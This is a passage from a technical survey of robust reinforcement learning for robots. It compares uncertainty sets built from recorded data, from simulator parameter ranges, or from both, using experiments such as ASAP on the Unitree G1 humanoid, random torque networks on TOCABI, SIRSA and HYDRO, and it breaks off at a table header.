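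When trained with varied parameters, a policy with memory reached the target in only 14% of real attempts, compared with 62% for the policy without memory, even though memory should let a policy identify the arm's dynamics during an attempt and adapt. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the attempts, which lasted six to eight seconds, were too short, or that the training needed more tuning. A separate network trained to estimate the parameters from recent movements had an average error of 11 to 13% of the range of its predictions, even in simulation. They point out that different combinations of parameters can produce the same movement.

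### How close the best setting comes

To test whether any setting of the simulator matches the real system, one can search for the setting that best reproduces recorded movements and measure the error that remains. This is more direct than observing a policy's failure, which does not show whether such a setting exists.

*ASAP* (2025) did this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 metres tall with 23 controlled joints. The first experiments used one simulator for training and a second in place of the real robot. The search covered the body's mass and centre of mass, and the strength of the joint controllers. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network to correct the robot's actions so that the training simulator followed the recorded movements. They then replayed recorded actions in the training simulator and measured the average distance between the simulated and recorded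 positions of the robot's body parts.

| Length of replay | Default parameters | Best parameters found | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 19.5 mm | 19.4 mm | 19.9 mm |
| 0.5 seconds | 33.3 mm | 32.1 mm | 26.8 mm |
| 1 second | 80.8 mm | 77.6 mm | 37.9 mm |

Over one second, choosing the best parameters removed only 4% of the error, while the learned correction removed 53%. Replacing the second simulator with a third gave similar results. A simulator-based set made from the parameter values searched would therefore have contained no member much closer to the target system than the default. The search used a limited grid, and a different choice of parameters might have given a better match.

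The best-fitting parameters did not always produce better policies either. For easy movements in the third simulator, retraining with them reduced the tracking error from 140 to 127 mm. For hard movements, it increased the error from 175 to 186 mm in the third simulator and from 148 to 165 mm in the second. Retraining with the learned correction gave 129 mm in both.

The real G1 has an ankle linkage that is difficult to model by conventional means. A correction learned from real recordings reduced the error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration that was not among the training movements. The hardware comparison did not include fitted parameters, so it shows that the simulator left out something the data contained, but other parameter values might have captured it.

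Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips, but the energetic movements overheated the motors and two robots broke, so the researchers used 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints. Data from real robots are likely to be scarcest for violent movements like these, so a data-derived set would be widest there.

### A humanoid on a soft mat

Cha and colleagues tested their argument about torques on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. Their method replaces most of the simulator's parameters with a small neural network that takes the robot's state and outputs extra torques of up to 50 newton metres per joint. The network's weights are drawn at random at the start of each episode rather than learned from data, so the policy trains against many different state-dependent disturbances.

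The policies were first trained in one simulator and tested in another, MuJoCo, with a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. One test added a spring to every joint, which none of the policies had been trained with. The table gives the average speed in metres per second.

| Variation in training | No change | Highest joint damping and friction | Springs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator parameters | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
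| Random forces | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Random networks | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

With the springs, two of the three policies trained on varied parameters collapsed and the third stood still. Policies trained with random forces did little better. Random forces tend to cancel out over time, whereas a spring always pushes the same way in the same position. The random networks are consistent in the same way, which may explain why policies trained with them did better, though those policies still lost more than half of the commanded speed.

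The policies trained on varied parameters were already slow without any change, so the springs cannot have caused the whole difference. The figure of 0.42 is also hard to reconcile with another test by Cha and colleagues, in which policies of the same kind had a typical speed error of only 0.20 under nominal conditions.

Moving slightly outside the parameter ranges reduced performance much less than adding a new effect. When Cha and colleagues widened all the ranges by 10%, the share of simulated robots that completed a 20-second walk fell from 94.1% to 89.5% for policies trained on varied parameters, and from 99.7% to 98.4% for those trained with random networks. In a third test, the robot walked on soft, uneven ground with modified feet. All three policies trained on varied parameters fell within six seconds, while all three trained with random networks kept walking for the full minute.

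Springs and soft ground are ordinary settings in MuJoCo, so a builder who had thought of them could have varied them. These tests show the harm from leaving out an effect that the simulator can represent, which is a different problem from an effect that no simulator can represent.

On the real robot, all the methods worked on the laboratory's uneven and slippery floor, with similar errors. The researchers then laid down a six-centimetre-thick gym mat and commanded a speed of 0.4 metres per second. Every policy trained on varied parameters fell. Some policies trained with random forces crossed the mat, while others fell or veered off course. Every policy trained with random networks crossed it. The parameter ranges had included ground friction 40% above and below its default, but no parameter made the ground soft.

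## What the builder of each set must know in advance

The builder of a simulator-based set must list in advance what may vary, and Cha and colleagues' list left out soft ground. Data-derived sets need no such list, but they have other requirements.

| | Data-derived set | Simulator-based set |
|---|---|---|
| State | Every variable that affects the next state | Every variable in the equations |
| Form of the dynamics | None for counts; a type of network for learned models | Equations of motion |
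| What may vary | No list | A list of parameters |
| How far it may vary | A confidence level or prior for sampling error; a chosen radius for later change | A range for each parameter, and which combinations can occur |
| Access | Visits to the state-action pairs that matter | A simulator with adjustable parameters |
| Differences between machines or periods | Records from several machines or periods | Ranges that span the differences |

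Builders can easily overlook which combinations of parameter values are plausible. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that training on implausible or inconsistent combinations can teach a policy the wrong regularities. *GzDRL* (2026), for example, scaled the mass and rotational inertia of a four-propeller drone independently, each by up to 10% either way. If a drone's layout stays the same, its inertia is proportional to its mass. Independent scaling, however, allows a drone with 10% less mass and 10% more inertia, which would need its mass to sit about 11% farther from the centre.

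### Prior knowledge in data-derived sets

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, object that domain randomisation requires a lot of expert knowledge, because someone must choose the parameters and their ranges. Much of this burden remains in other forms when the set is built from recorded data, even though the data seem to remove it.

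The builder must first choose which variables the state includes. Adding the weather (wet or dry) and three load levels multiplies the number of state-action pairs by six, so the same number of visits per pair takes six times as many records. The builder therefore has to decide which variables to leave out, and the counts average over those variables, as they did over wet and dry days in the tile example.

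Assumptions about structure can reduce the amount of data needed. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) builds count-based sets for factored models. The builder declares beforehand which variables affect which, and the method pools all records that agree on the relevant variables. For example, a warehouse model with 20 floor sections, three loads and ten battery levels has 600 states. If slipping depends only on the floor section and the load, there are 60 groups of records per action instead of 600, and the radius shrinks to about a third. But if a low battery also weakens the brakes, the pooled frequency averages over battery levels that behave differently, and the narrower set may exclude the true slip probability at low charge.

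With learned models, the type of network also matters. Suppose a command moves the robot 1 metre, except that one time in ten it slips and moves only 0.2 metres. If the network predicts a Gaussian, the best fit has a mean of 0.92 metres and a standard deviation of 0.24 metres. It gives a movement of 0.2 metres or less a probability of about 0.1% instead of 10%, however many slips the records contain. Every member of an ensemble of these networks has the same flaw.

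Credible sets also require the builder to specify a prior. Suppose an agent slips once in four passes over a tile whose true slip probability is 0.5. A uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 0.66. A prior with a mean slip probability of 5%, weighted as 20 earlier passes, gives a limit of 0.19, far below the true probability.

### Choosing a radius or a range

No formula like the one for sampling error exists for a radius $\rho$ that represents future change, or for a simulator's parameter ranges.

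Engineers usually begin by choosing ranges from judgement and physical limits. For the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues used a mass of 10 to 14 kilograms (12 by default), motors up to 20% stronger or weaker, and sensor delays of up to 40 milliseconds. In *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC* (2023), Tagliabue and How train a drone's policy to imitate a controller that tolerates bounded disturbances such as wind. Their method doesn't need a simulator with varied parameters, but the designer must supply the bounds. Other methods fit the ranges to recorded data, as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes.

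A radius is harder to judge than a mass because it has no physical unit. A total variation radius is still fairly easy to interpret. If it is 0.1, any system in the set can be matched with the nominal one so that both move to the same next state at least 90% of the time. A KL radius of $\rho$ limits total variation to at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$, so a KL radius of 0.02 also limits it to 0.1. For a Wasserstein set, the builder must also choose the distance between states, and the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this distance encodes which perturbations count as plausible.

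Past prediction errors can also suggest a radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which concerns robust optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, trains a model to predict a high quantile of its own forecast errors. At the 95% level, the training loss penalises a radius that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. Such a radius covers future changes only if similar changes caused errors in the past.

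In experiments, researchers can use the true dynamics to choose the uncertainty set. In *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), the planner's model uses one slip probability and the test environment uses another, and the experimenters choose a radius large enough for the set to contain the true probability. Such results show what a well-chosen set can achieve, but not how to choose one for an unknown system.

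### Why records of one system are not enough

Suppose each robot from a factory has its own slip probability. A million passes by one robot determine that robot's probability almost exactly, but they are still a single draw from the factory's output. The builder cannot estimate the spread between robots from that draw without already knowing something about the average or the limits. Similarly, records from a period in which nothing changed do not show how much a floor can wear.

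Data from several robots do provide this information. Suppose engineers fix a policy and then test it on $n$ robots drawn at random from the same production line. As with the members of an ensemble, the probability that the policy does worse on the next robot than on every robot tested is at most $1/(n+1)$, so 95% confidence requires nineteen robots. Collecting more records from each robot does not change this number.

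*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) turns this idea into a full guarantee. It assumes that environments are independent draws from an unknown distribution, and it splits the sampled environments into two groups. The method computes a robust policy from the first group. For each environment in the second, it records trajectories, builds a set of kernels that contains the true one with high confidence, and computes the policy's worst-case performance over that set. From these values it derives a performance level and a bound on the risk that the policy performs below that level in a new environment. The builder doesn't have to choose a range, but the guarantee no longer applies if new environments come from a different distribution, such as robots from another factory.

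### What a wrong range costs

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports the extreme case of a narrow range, a policy trained without randomisation or noise. It survived 95% of simulated runs, about as many as the randomised policies, but on the real robot, strong vibrations made it fall at once. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a legged robot's policy that had been trained on ranges for normal conditions failed every real trial with an added load of 15 kilograms and every trial on an oiled plastic sheet. After further training with about 30 minutes of real data for each condition, it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on the oil.

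The right radius depends on how much the deployed system differs from the training system. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested radii from 1 to 50 on a simulated hopping robot. A small radius was enough when the test noise was 0.05, but at 0.2 a radius of 1 gave poor results, and radii of 20 or 50 restored performance. A builder who does not know the noise level at deployment cannot tell whether a small radius will be enough.

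Ranges that are too wide also do harm. When Zhang and colleagues randomised the gain of the A1's joint controllers over a large range, the robot failed to learn even in simulation. With a small range it learned, but the policy did not transfer to the real robot. Cha and colleagues measured an error in their humanoid's forward speed of 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with their chosen ranges and 0.27 with wide ones. They had tuned the chosen ranges for this trade-off, so the comparison shows that ranges can be too narrow or too wide, but not how to choose suitable ones without such tests.

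Training on a wider range of environments does not always improve performance, even when narrower ranges exclude the test environments. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths of domain randomisation on simulated control tasks. In one series of tests, the 15 test environments lay away from the default settings, and only the two widest training ranges overlapped with them. Policies trained on these two ranges did not consistently outperform those trained on the narrower ones. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, policies trained on the narrowest range did well although it contained none of the test environments.

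In the drone experiment in *GzDRL*, a policy trained with modest parameter ranges outperformed one trained with fixed parameters, but the ranges may not be the reason. In 1,000 episodes with varied parameters, the policy trained with 10% variation scored 643 on average, and the one trained without variation scored 440. However, the second policy had scored only 428 during its own training, so the varied parameters do not appear to have hurt it.

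### Learning the shape of the set

Since the builder rarely knows the right set, several methods are designed to require less prior knowledge. Methods like RARL, for example, train an adversary without an explicit set, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that they give no formal certificate of robustness.

Uncertainty Set Regularization (Zhang et al., 2022) starts from a transition function with parameters $w$, whose nominal value is $\bar w$. To first order, the worst parameter change within a ball of radius $\alpha$ around $\bar w$ lowers the expected value of the next state by $\alpha\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient of that expected value with respect to $w$. The algorithm subtracts a penalty of this kind at every update instead of searching for the worst transition function.

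A ball allows the same change in every direction. The adversarial version replaces it with an ellipsoid whose half-width in direction $i$ is $\alpha|g_i|/\|g\|$, so the set is widest for the parameters that affect the value most. With two parameters whose sensitivities are in the ratio 4 to 3, the half-widths are $0.8\alpha$ and $0.6\alpha$. At the same $\alpha$, the ellipsoid lies inside the ball, so the method is less conservative about parameters that have little effect on the value but adds no protection against changes in those that have a large effect.

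In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the coordinates of each recorded next state as the parameters $w$, rather than masses or friction values. The set therefore allows small shifts of the next state and requires no adjustable simulator.

Policies were trained at the default settings of six tasks from the Real-World RL suite, then tested while one of four physical parameters at a time was varied over 20 values. The score was the 10th percentile of the returns at each value, averaged over the range. Among six methods, the adversarial set had the best average rank on four tasks, tied for first on the fifth and came second on the sixth. Its gains over training without regularisation were uneven. On a four-legged walking task with varied friction, the score rose from 684 to 970, out of a possible 1,000. On a standing task with varied joint damping, it fell from 607 to 515, though each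 of those two scores had a spread of over 100.

They then ran 50 trials per policy on a real A1. The regularised policy could stand, but the standard one could not. In the walking task, the regularised policy moved all the robot's legs but did much worse than in simulation, and the standard policy hardly moved any. Domain randomisation over the ranges given earlier did better at walking, so the expert knowledge behind those ranges was still useful.

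The builder must still choose the size of the set. Zhang and colleagues raised $\alpha$ until performance in the nominal environment dropped. This rule gives roughly the most robustness possible without reducing nominal performance, and it uses no information about the system at deployment. They suggest automating it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tune the weight of a robustness penalty during training, but for errors in the agent's observations rather than in the dynamics. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) also addresses observation errors, for which it constructs non-uniform sets.

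### Training over many possible sets

SIRSA, the method in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022), postpones the choice of range until deployment. It trains one policy on many uncertainty sets and gives the policy the current set as an input, specified by a centre and a width for each parameter.

The set also narrows during an episode. An ensemble of networks predicts the parameters from recent movements. The mean of the predictions becomes the new centre, and their standard deviation becomes the new width. To update the policy, SIRSA samples settings from the current set and uses only the fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest predicted values.

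In one test, a robot arm has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes all sizes. After a few steps the arm can work out how strong its movements are, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying to insert it. A good policy therefore adapts to the movement strength and stays cautious about the peg size.

The next table gives the lowest return over 50 settings drawn from each test set, averaged over 20 sets and 10 training runs. EPOpt trains on the worst episodes from the full parameter range.

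| Method | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, full range | 2,272 | 43 |
| EPOpt, with the set as an input | 3,806 | 71 |
| Identification of parameters, average objective | 3,774 | 74 |
| SIRSA | 4,146 | 83 |

Xie and colleagues attribute EPOpt's low scores to excessive caution over the full range. But poor optimisation must account for part of the gap on the half-cheetah, because EPOpt scored only 1,516 even on the full range, the set it had trained for, while the version with the set as an input scored 3,360. Caution is a more convincing explanation for peg insertion, where a policy that must handle every peg size has to use the farther box even for small pegs.

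In another test, the policies' starting sets missed the true parameters, which lay between 1.25 and 2 widths from the centre. SIRSA's performance declined more slowly than that of the robust methods without identification, because its estimate could move outside the starting set. SIRSA removes the need to commit to a single range before training, but it still needs a list of parameters, outer limits for them, and a simulator that reveals their values during training.

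Later methods follow the same idea. *GRAM* (2024) adapts to conditions like those in training and uses a separate robust mode for unfamiliar ones. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) computes a finite set of policies before deployment and selects among them as evidence accumulates. Adaptation has its own limits, though the survey *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) presents it as a way to address policies that are typically robust only to the conditions they were trained in.

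### Shifting recorded transitions

Queeney and colleagues' method of shifting recorded next states needs neither a list of parameters nor an adjustable simulator. It uses an uncertainty set defined by optimal transport, a generalisation of the Wasserstein distance in which the builder chooses the penalty for moving probability from one next state to another. They prove that, under mild conditions, shifting each next state drawn from the nominal kernel can produce the worst distribution in this set. The method can therefore search over shifts instead of distributions, using a neural network that learns the shifts from ordinary recorded transitions.

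In the experiments, the network changes each coordinate $i$ of a movement from state $s$ to next state $\hat s'$ by a fraction $\delta_i$:

$$s'_i=s_i+(\hat s'_i-s_i)(1+\delta_i).$$

The root mean square of $\delta$ over the recorded transitions may not exceed 0.02. If a robot moved from 10 to 10.5 metres, a 2% change in that movement puts it at 10.49 or 10.51. Because the limit applies to the average, the network could change one transition in a hundred by 20% and leave the rest unchanged.

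The shifts affect only the value updates, so the agent never experiences them, which matters when training takes place on a real machine. Queeney and colleagues' method earned 6% more reward than standard training over the perturbed tests and had the lowest safety costs during training. A competing method, which replaced 10% of the agent's actions with harmful ones during training, kept policies safe about as often, but it earned 5% less reward than standard training and had the highest safety costs while learning.

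The builder still has to choose the transport cost and the radius, which Queeney and colleagues list as a limitation. The percentage form scales each perturbation by the nominal change in state, so if the nominal robot does not move sideways, $\hat s'_i=s_i$ in that direction and no value of $\delta_i$ can produce a sideways slip. To account for slipping, the builder would have to know that it is possible and choose a different transport cost. *Fuz-RL* (2026) divides an uncertainty set into nested levels with increasing radii, which makes the result depend less on a single radius, but someone must still choose the largest.

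## Sets that combine a simulator with data

A simulator's equations link the dynamics of different states, so data from one state can help estimate the dynamics of another. Data can also replace guessed parameter ranges and reveal errors in the equations. Methods that combine a simulator with data differ in how much of the simulator they keep.

### A confidence region for the parameters

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, start from a model whose transition probabilities are known formulas in a few unknown parameters. One of their examples is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. A command gets through with probability

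$$v_1\omega_1+v_2\omega_2,$$

where $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the channels' reliabilities and the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ depend on the rover's position. The builder knows the weights but not the reliabilities. The method has five steps:

1. Record transitions and count how often each next state followed each state-action pair.
2. Pool the counts of all transitions that have the same formula.
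3. Compute a confidence interval $[l_f,u_f]$ for each formula $f$, dividing the tolerated error probability $\delta$ equally among the formulas.
4. Keep the parameter values that satisfy every interval at once:

$$\mathcal U=\{\omega:\ l_f\le f(\omega)\le u_f\ \text{ for every formula } f\}.$$

5. Use the kernels that these parameter values produce as the uncertainty set, and compute a robust policy for it.

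Suppose the weights are $(0.8, 0.2)$ at one position and $(0.2, 0.8)$ at another, and the success probabilities estimated from the records lie in $[0.70, 0.80]$ and $[0.40, 0.50]$. The rover has never been to a third position, where the weights are $(0.5, 0.5)$. With counts alone, any success probability would be possible there. But adding the first two constraints gives $\omega_1+\omega_2$ between 1.10 and 1.30, so the success probability at the third position lies between 0.55 and 0.65.

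If the formulas are right, $\mathcal U$ contains the true parameters with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it does, a policy's worst-case return over the set is a lower bound on its real return. This guarantee holds for a finite number of records, unlike the one for Wiesemann's likelihood region, which also uses known structure. It assumes independent samples, so the earlier caution about trajectories applies.

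The shared parameters make the set non-rectangular, and finding the best robust policy for such a set is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set in one of three ways that all preserve the guarantee. The tightest lets the adversary choose a different point of $\mathcal U$ for every state-action pair, and requires solving a small optimisation problem for each pair in every pass. Another needs less computation. It finds the lowest and highest values of each formula over $\mathcal U$ once, and uses them as the endpoints of refined intervals.

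The version that needs the least computation finds the range of each parameter separately and evaluates the formulas over the resulting box. In the rover example, the box is $[0.77, 0.93]$ for $\omega_1$ and $[0.27, 0.43]$ for $\omega_2$. It allows a success probability between 0.67 and 0.83 at the first position. This range is wider than the one obtained directly from the records because the box does not require a high $\omega_1$ to go with a low $\omega_2$.

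The experiments used six benchmark problems with 100,000 trajectories each and a confidence level of 99.9%. For each set, Schnitzer and colleagues computed the lowest and highest return of the policy optimal under the true kernel. The table gives these ranges for the largest version of each problem. The aircraft and rover figures are probabilities of success, and the others are expected totals. The baseline already pools transitions with identical formulas, so the gains come only from linking different formulas.

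| Problem | States | Pooled intervals | Refined intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Engagement | 19,994 | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |
| Glider | 4,757 | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 |
| Parallel betting | 151,556 | 13 to 110 | No result in two hours |

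For the rover, the refined intervals guarantee a success probability of about 0.60 and take only 6% longer to compute than the pooled intervals, which guarantee nothing. Parallel betting has 185,209 distinct formulas, too many to refine in the time allowed, but the box method still narrowed its range to 25.4–31.7. In the middle-sized glider problem, at least one of the published figures must be wrong, because the pooled and refined ranges do not overlap even though the refined set should lie inside the pooled one.

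In a second experiment, the program updated its set while collecting data. The tightest set needed as few as about a tenth as many trajectories as the pooled intervals to reach a given guarantee.

### Pooling the records of two tiles

In all these benchmarks, the true system obeyed the assumed formulas. The two slippery tiles show what happens when it does not.

The simulator has one friction value, so it gives both tiles the same slip probability. The method then pools the 20 slips in 100 passes over tile A with the single slip in 4 passes over tile B. For 21 slips in 104 passes, the estimate is 0.20, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of

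$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\times104}}\approx0.13$$

at 95% confidence. The interval is about $[0.07, 0.34]$.

If both tiles really had a slip probability of 0.2, this would raise the guaranteed chance of crossing from 0.006 with separate intervals to 0.44. The real chance would be 0.64. Having only four passes over B would hardly matter, because every pass over A would also be evidence about B.

But B's slip probability is 0.5, well outside the interval. The real chance of crossing is 0.40, so the guarantee of 0.44 is false. More passes in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 0.21 and raise the guarantee towards 0.62.

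Schnitzer and colleagues' method can reveal a wrong formula. $\mathcal U$ is empty when no parameter value satisfies all the intervals. If the formulas are right, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, so an empty $\mathcal U$ is evidence against them. Using the intervals separately would not reveal the conflict, because no single parameter value would have to satisfy them all.

For the tiles, however, the check cannot fail. Both tiles have the same formula, so the method pools their counts and computes only one interval, with no second interval to compare it with. The builder could compute separate intervals before pooling, but these overlap after four passes over B and only separate clearly by 400. Detecting the error therefore takes many records from B, which pooling was supposed to make unnecessary.

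The method relies on the simulator's formulas and uses data only to estimate their parameters. It also needs formulas for the transition probabilities, which a physics simulator such as MuJoCo does not normally provide.

### Fitting a distribution over simulator settings

Even without formulas, one can run the simulator at many settings and compare the results with records. SimOpt, which Chebotar and colleagues presented in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), alternated between training a policy on randomised simulators and running it on a real robot. After each round, it adjusted the distribution of simulator settings to bring the simulated movements closer to the real ones.

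Running half-trained policies on a robot can be dangerous, so later methods use existing recordings instead. BayesSim, by Ramos and colleagues (2019), trains a network to predict a posterior distribution over simulator settings from recorded movements. DROID, by Tsai and colleagues (2021), tunes the settings until the simulator reproduces a single human demonstration. DROPO, by Tiboni and colleagues (2023), fits the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over the settings. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, DROPO's policies transferred better on standard benchmarks than those from BayesSim, DROID and uniform randomisation.

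That paper gives a theory for methods of this last kind. Let $p_{\mu,\Sigma}$ be a Gaussian distribution over settings with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The fit chooses the mean and covariance that make the recorded transitions most probable:

$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal D}\ln\,\mathbb E_{\omega\sim p_{\mu,\Sigma}}\big[P_\omega(s,a,s')\big].$$

Training then maximises the policy's average return over settings drawn from the fitted distribution. One could instead use a region that holds, say, 95% of the fitted probability as an uncertainty set and train the policy for the worst setting in it.

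### When the fit converges

The central theorem states that, as records accumulate, the fitted mean converges to the real system's setting $\omega^*$ and the fitted spread converges to zero. It needs several conditions:

- The real system corresponds to some setting of the simulator.
- The simulator's transition probabilities are bounded and vary continuously with the setting, and the search covers a bounded range of settings.
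- Every recorded transition has at least a fixed positive probability under every candidate distribution.
- At the recorded state-action pairs, only the true setting with zero spread reproduces the real dynamics.
- The recorded transitions are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

Two of these conditions can be weaker. A long run whose statistics do not drift can replace independent draws, and a limit on how often very improbable transitions occur can replace the fixed positive probability, which Gaussian noise would violate. Under these weaker conditions, large errors become ever less likely as the number of records grows. With the original conditions and an extra one on smoothness, the estimate converges with probability 1. The paper argues that simulators with smooth physics satisfy the extra condition, but a robot's motion changes abruptly when its foot strikes the ground. Neither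 result gives the number of records needed.

The shrinking spread is desirable when estimating a fixed system, but a set made from the fitted distribution then contains little more than the robot as it was during the recordings. A builder who expects the brakes to wear has to widen the set again.

If the simulator is wrong, some spread can remain in the fitted distribution over its parameter $\omega$. Suppose the simulator predicts that a crate slides a distance $\omega$ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, while the real distances have a standard deviation of 5. The best Gaussian over $\omega$ then has a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, since $3^2+4^2=5^2$. This spread represents whatever the simulator omits, perhaps patches of rougher floor. But training draws one $\omega$ per episode and keeps it fixed, while the real floor may change from one slide to the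 next.

The condition that only the true setting fits the data can fail even in a very simple simulator. If the parameter is the slip probability itself, a setting drawn at random for each pass produces a slip with probability

$$\mathbb E[\omega]=\mu.$$

The same records are therefore equally probable under a distribution concentrated at 0.2 and under one spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3. Fitting to such records finds the mean of the distribution but not its width, however many records there are.

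Poor data coverage causes a similar problem. The warehouse robot's stopping distance depends on its mass divided by its braking force, so records of braking without a load cannot distinguish a robot of 60 kilograms with 100 newtons of braking force from one of 90 kilograms with 150 newtons. At 2 metres per second, both stop in 1.2 metres. With a load of 20 kilograms, the lighter robot needs 1.60 metres and the heavier one 1.47, so one set of recordings with a known load would be enough to tell them apart.

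For such cases, *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* proves that the estimate approaches the collection of distributions that fit the recorded pairs equally well. But the estimate may end up anywhere in this collection. For example, the fitted distribution could be centered on the heavier robot with almost no spread, which would leave out the lighter one. The confidence region of Schnitzer and colleagues avoids this by keeping every setting that agrees with the data.

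When no simulator setting matches the real system, the fit converges to the distribution that makes the records most probable, and that distribution depends on where the robot has been. The simulator here gives tiles A and B the same slip probability, and fitting it to data cannot change that. With 25 passes over A for each pass over B, the fitted slip probability tends to 0.21, which predicts a 62% chance of crossing. With equal numbers of passes, it tends to 0.35, which predicts 42%. The real chance is 40% in both cases.

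### Correcting the simulator's predictions

If no setting fits, a builder can use the recordings to correct the simulator's output. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) includes one such method, HyMOPO, a variant of MOPO. HyMOPO runs the simulator on every recorded state and action, then trains a network to predict the difference between the recorded next state and the simulator's. The corrected prediction is the simulator's next state plus the network's output.

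*ASAP* corrects the action instead. The researchers first train policies in simulation, run them on the robot and record the results. They then place the simulated robot in a recorded state and apply the recorded action plus a correction $\Delta(s,a)$ from a network. Reinforcement learning trains this network, with a higher reward the closer the simulated next state comes to the recorded one and a penalty for large corrections. Once the network is fixed, the corrected simulator is

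$$s'=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s,\ a+\Delta(s,a)\big).$$

The policies continue training in this simulator and then run on the real robot without the correction.

Suppose the simulated leg motors are stronger than the real ones, so the robot can jump in simulation but not in reality. The network learns to weaken the leg commands so that the simulated robot can't jump either. With further training, the policy learns to work within the real motors' limits.

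In the tests between simulators described earlier, this correction removed much more of the error over one second of replay than the best parameters did. *ASAP* also reports lower tracking errors with the correction than with domain randomisation or a network that corrects the next state directly. On the real G1, policies trained with the correction had lower errors than uncorrected policies trained with basic domain randomisation.

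The corrected simulator keeps all of the original equations, because the correction acts only through the joint commands. It can therefore reproduce a real movement only if some joint command would cause that movement in the simulator. It can reproduce the effect of weak motors, but it may not reproduce a push on the robot's shoulder, since the joints cannot always move the body in the same way. An additive correction like HyMOPO's doesn't have this limit, but it could predict a foot below the floor.

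Both kinds of correction replace one nominal model with a better one. To get an uncertainty set, the builder still has to choose a radius around the new model or train several corrections and use them as an ensemble. The recordings also limit how accurate a correction can be. *ASAP* collected them with early policies, and a policy that learns to move differently can leave the region where the network had data.

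### Adding simulated transitions to scarce data

A simulator can also supply extra training data for a set that is centred on the real system. Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Cross-domain Robust Reinforcement Learning*, begin with robust fitted Q-iteration, Panaganti and colleagues' method for total variation sets, which they found does much worse when data are scarce. Their algorithm, HYDRO, adds transitions from one imperfect simulator with fixed parameters. (Earlier methods such as *H2O+* (2023), which reports gains in both simulated and real-world experiments, also combine records with an imperfect simulator, but they do not optimise for a worst case.)

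When Le Pham Van and colleagues simply added simulated transitions to the scarce records, the robust policy performed no better than one trained on the records alone, and sometimes worse. HYDRO therefore selects transitions in two stages.

The first stage trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the target system's records. It then discards any simulated transition for which the largest difference between two models' predictions exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a fixed multiple of the largest such difference on the records.

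The second stage compares the simulator with the worst case in the uncertainty set. For each remaining pair, it estimates the gap

$$\Lambda(s,a)=\Big|\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim P_{\text{sim}}}\big[V(s')\big]-\min_{q:\ \mathrm{TV}(q,\hat P(s,a))\le\rho}\mathbb E_{s'\sim q}\big[V(s')\big]\ \Big|,$$

where $\hat P$ is the learned model of the target system. Transitions with a small gap get a high priority, $1/(1+\Lambda)$, and HYDRO trains mostly on those. It applies the robust update to the real records and the ordinary update to the simulated transitions.

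In the earlier example with next-state values of 10, 5 and 0, the nominal mean is 9 and the worst-case mean at radius 0.1 is 8. A simulated transition with an expected next-state value of 8.2 gets a priority of 0.83, and one with a value of 5 gets 0.25. If the simulator matched the target system exactly, the value would be 9 and the priority only 0.5. HYDRO gives higher priority to simulated outcomes that are about as bad as the worst case because its ordinary update has no other source of pessimism. Performance dropped significantly when Le Pham Van and colleagues measured the gap to the nominal target system instead of the worst case.

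The experiments tested HYDRO on three MuJoCo robots with 100,000 recorded transitions each, a tenth as many as in the standard datasets. The simulators differed from the target system in one or several parts of the robot's body. The next table gives average returns over 30 runs for two tests on the half-cheetah and one on Walker2d, each varying one property of the environment. PQL is a non-robust offline method, and H2O, the predecessor of H2O+, is a non-robust method that also uses the simulator.

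| Method | Data | Half-cheetah, joint stiffness | Half-cheetah, motor range | Walker2d, gravity |
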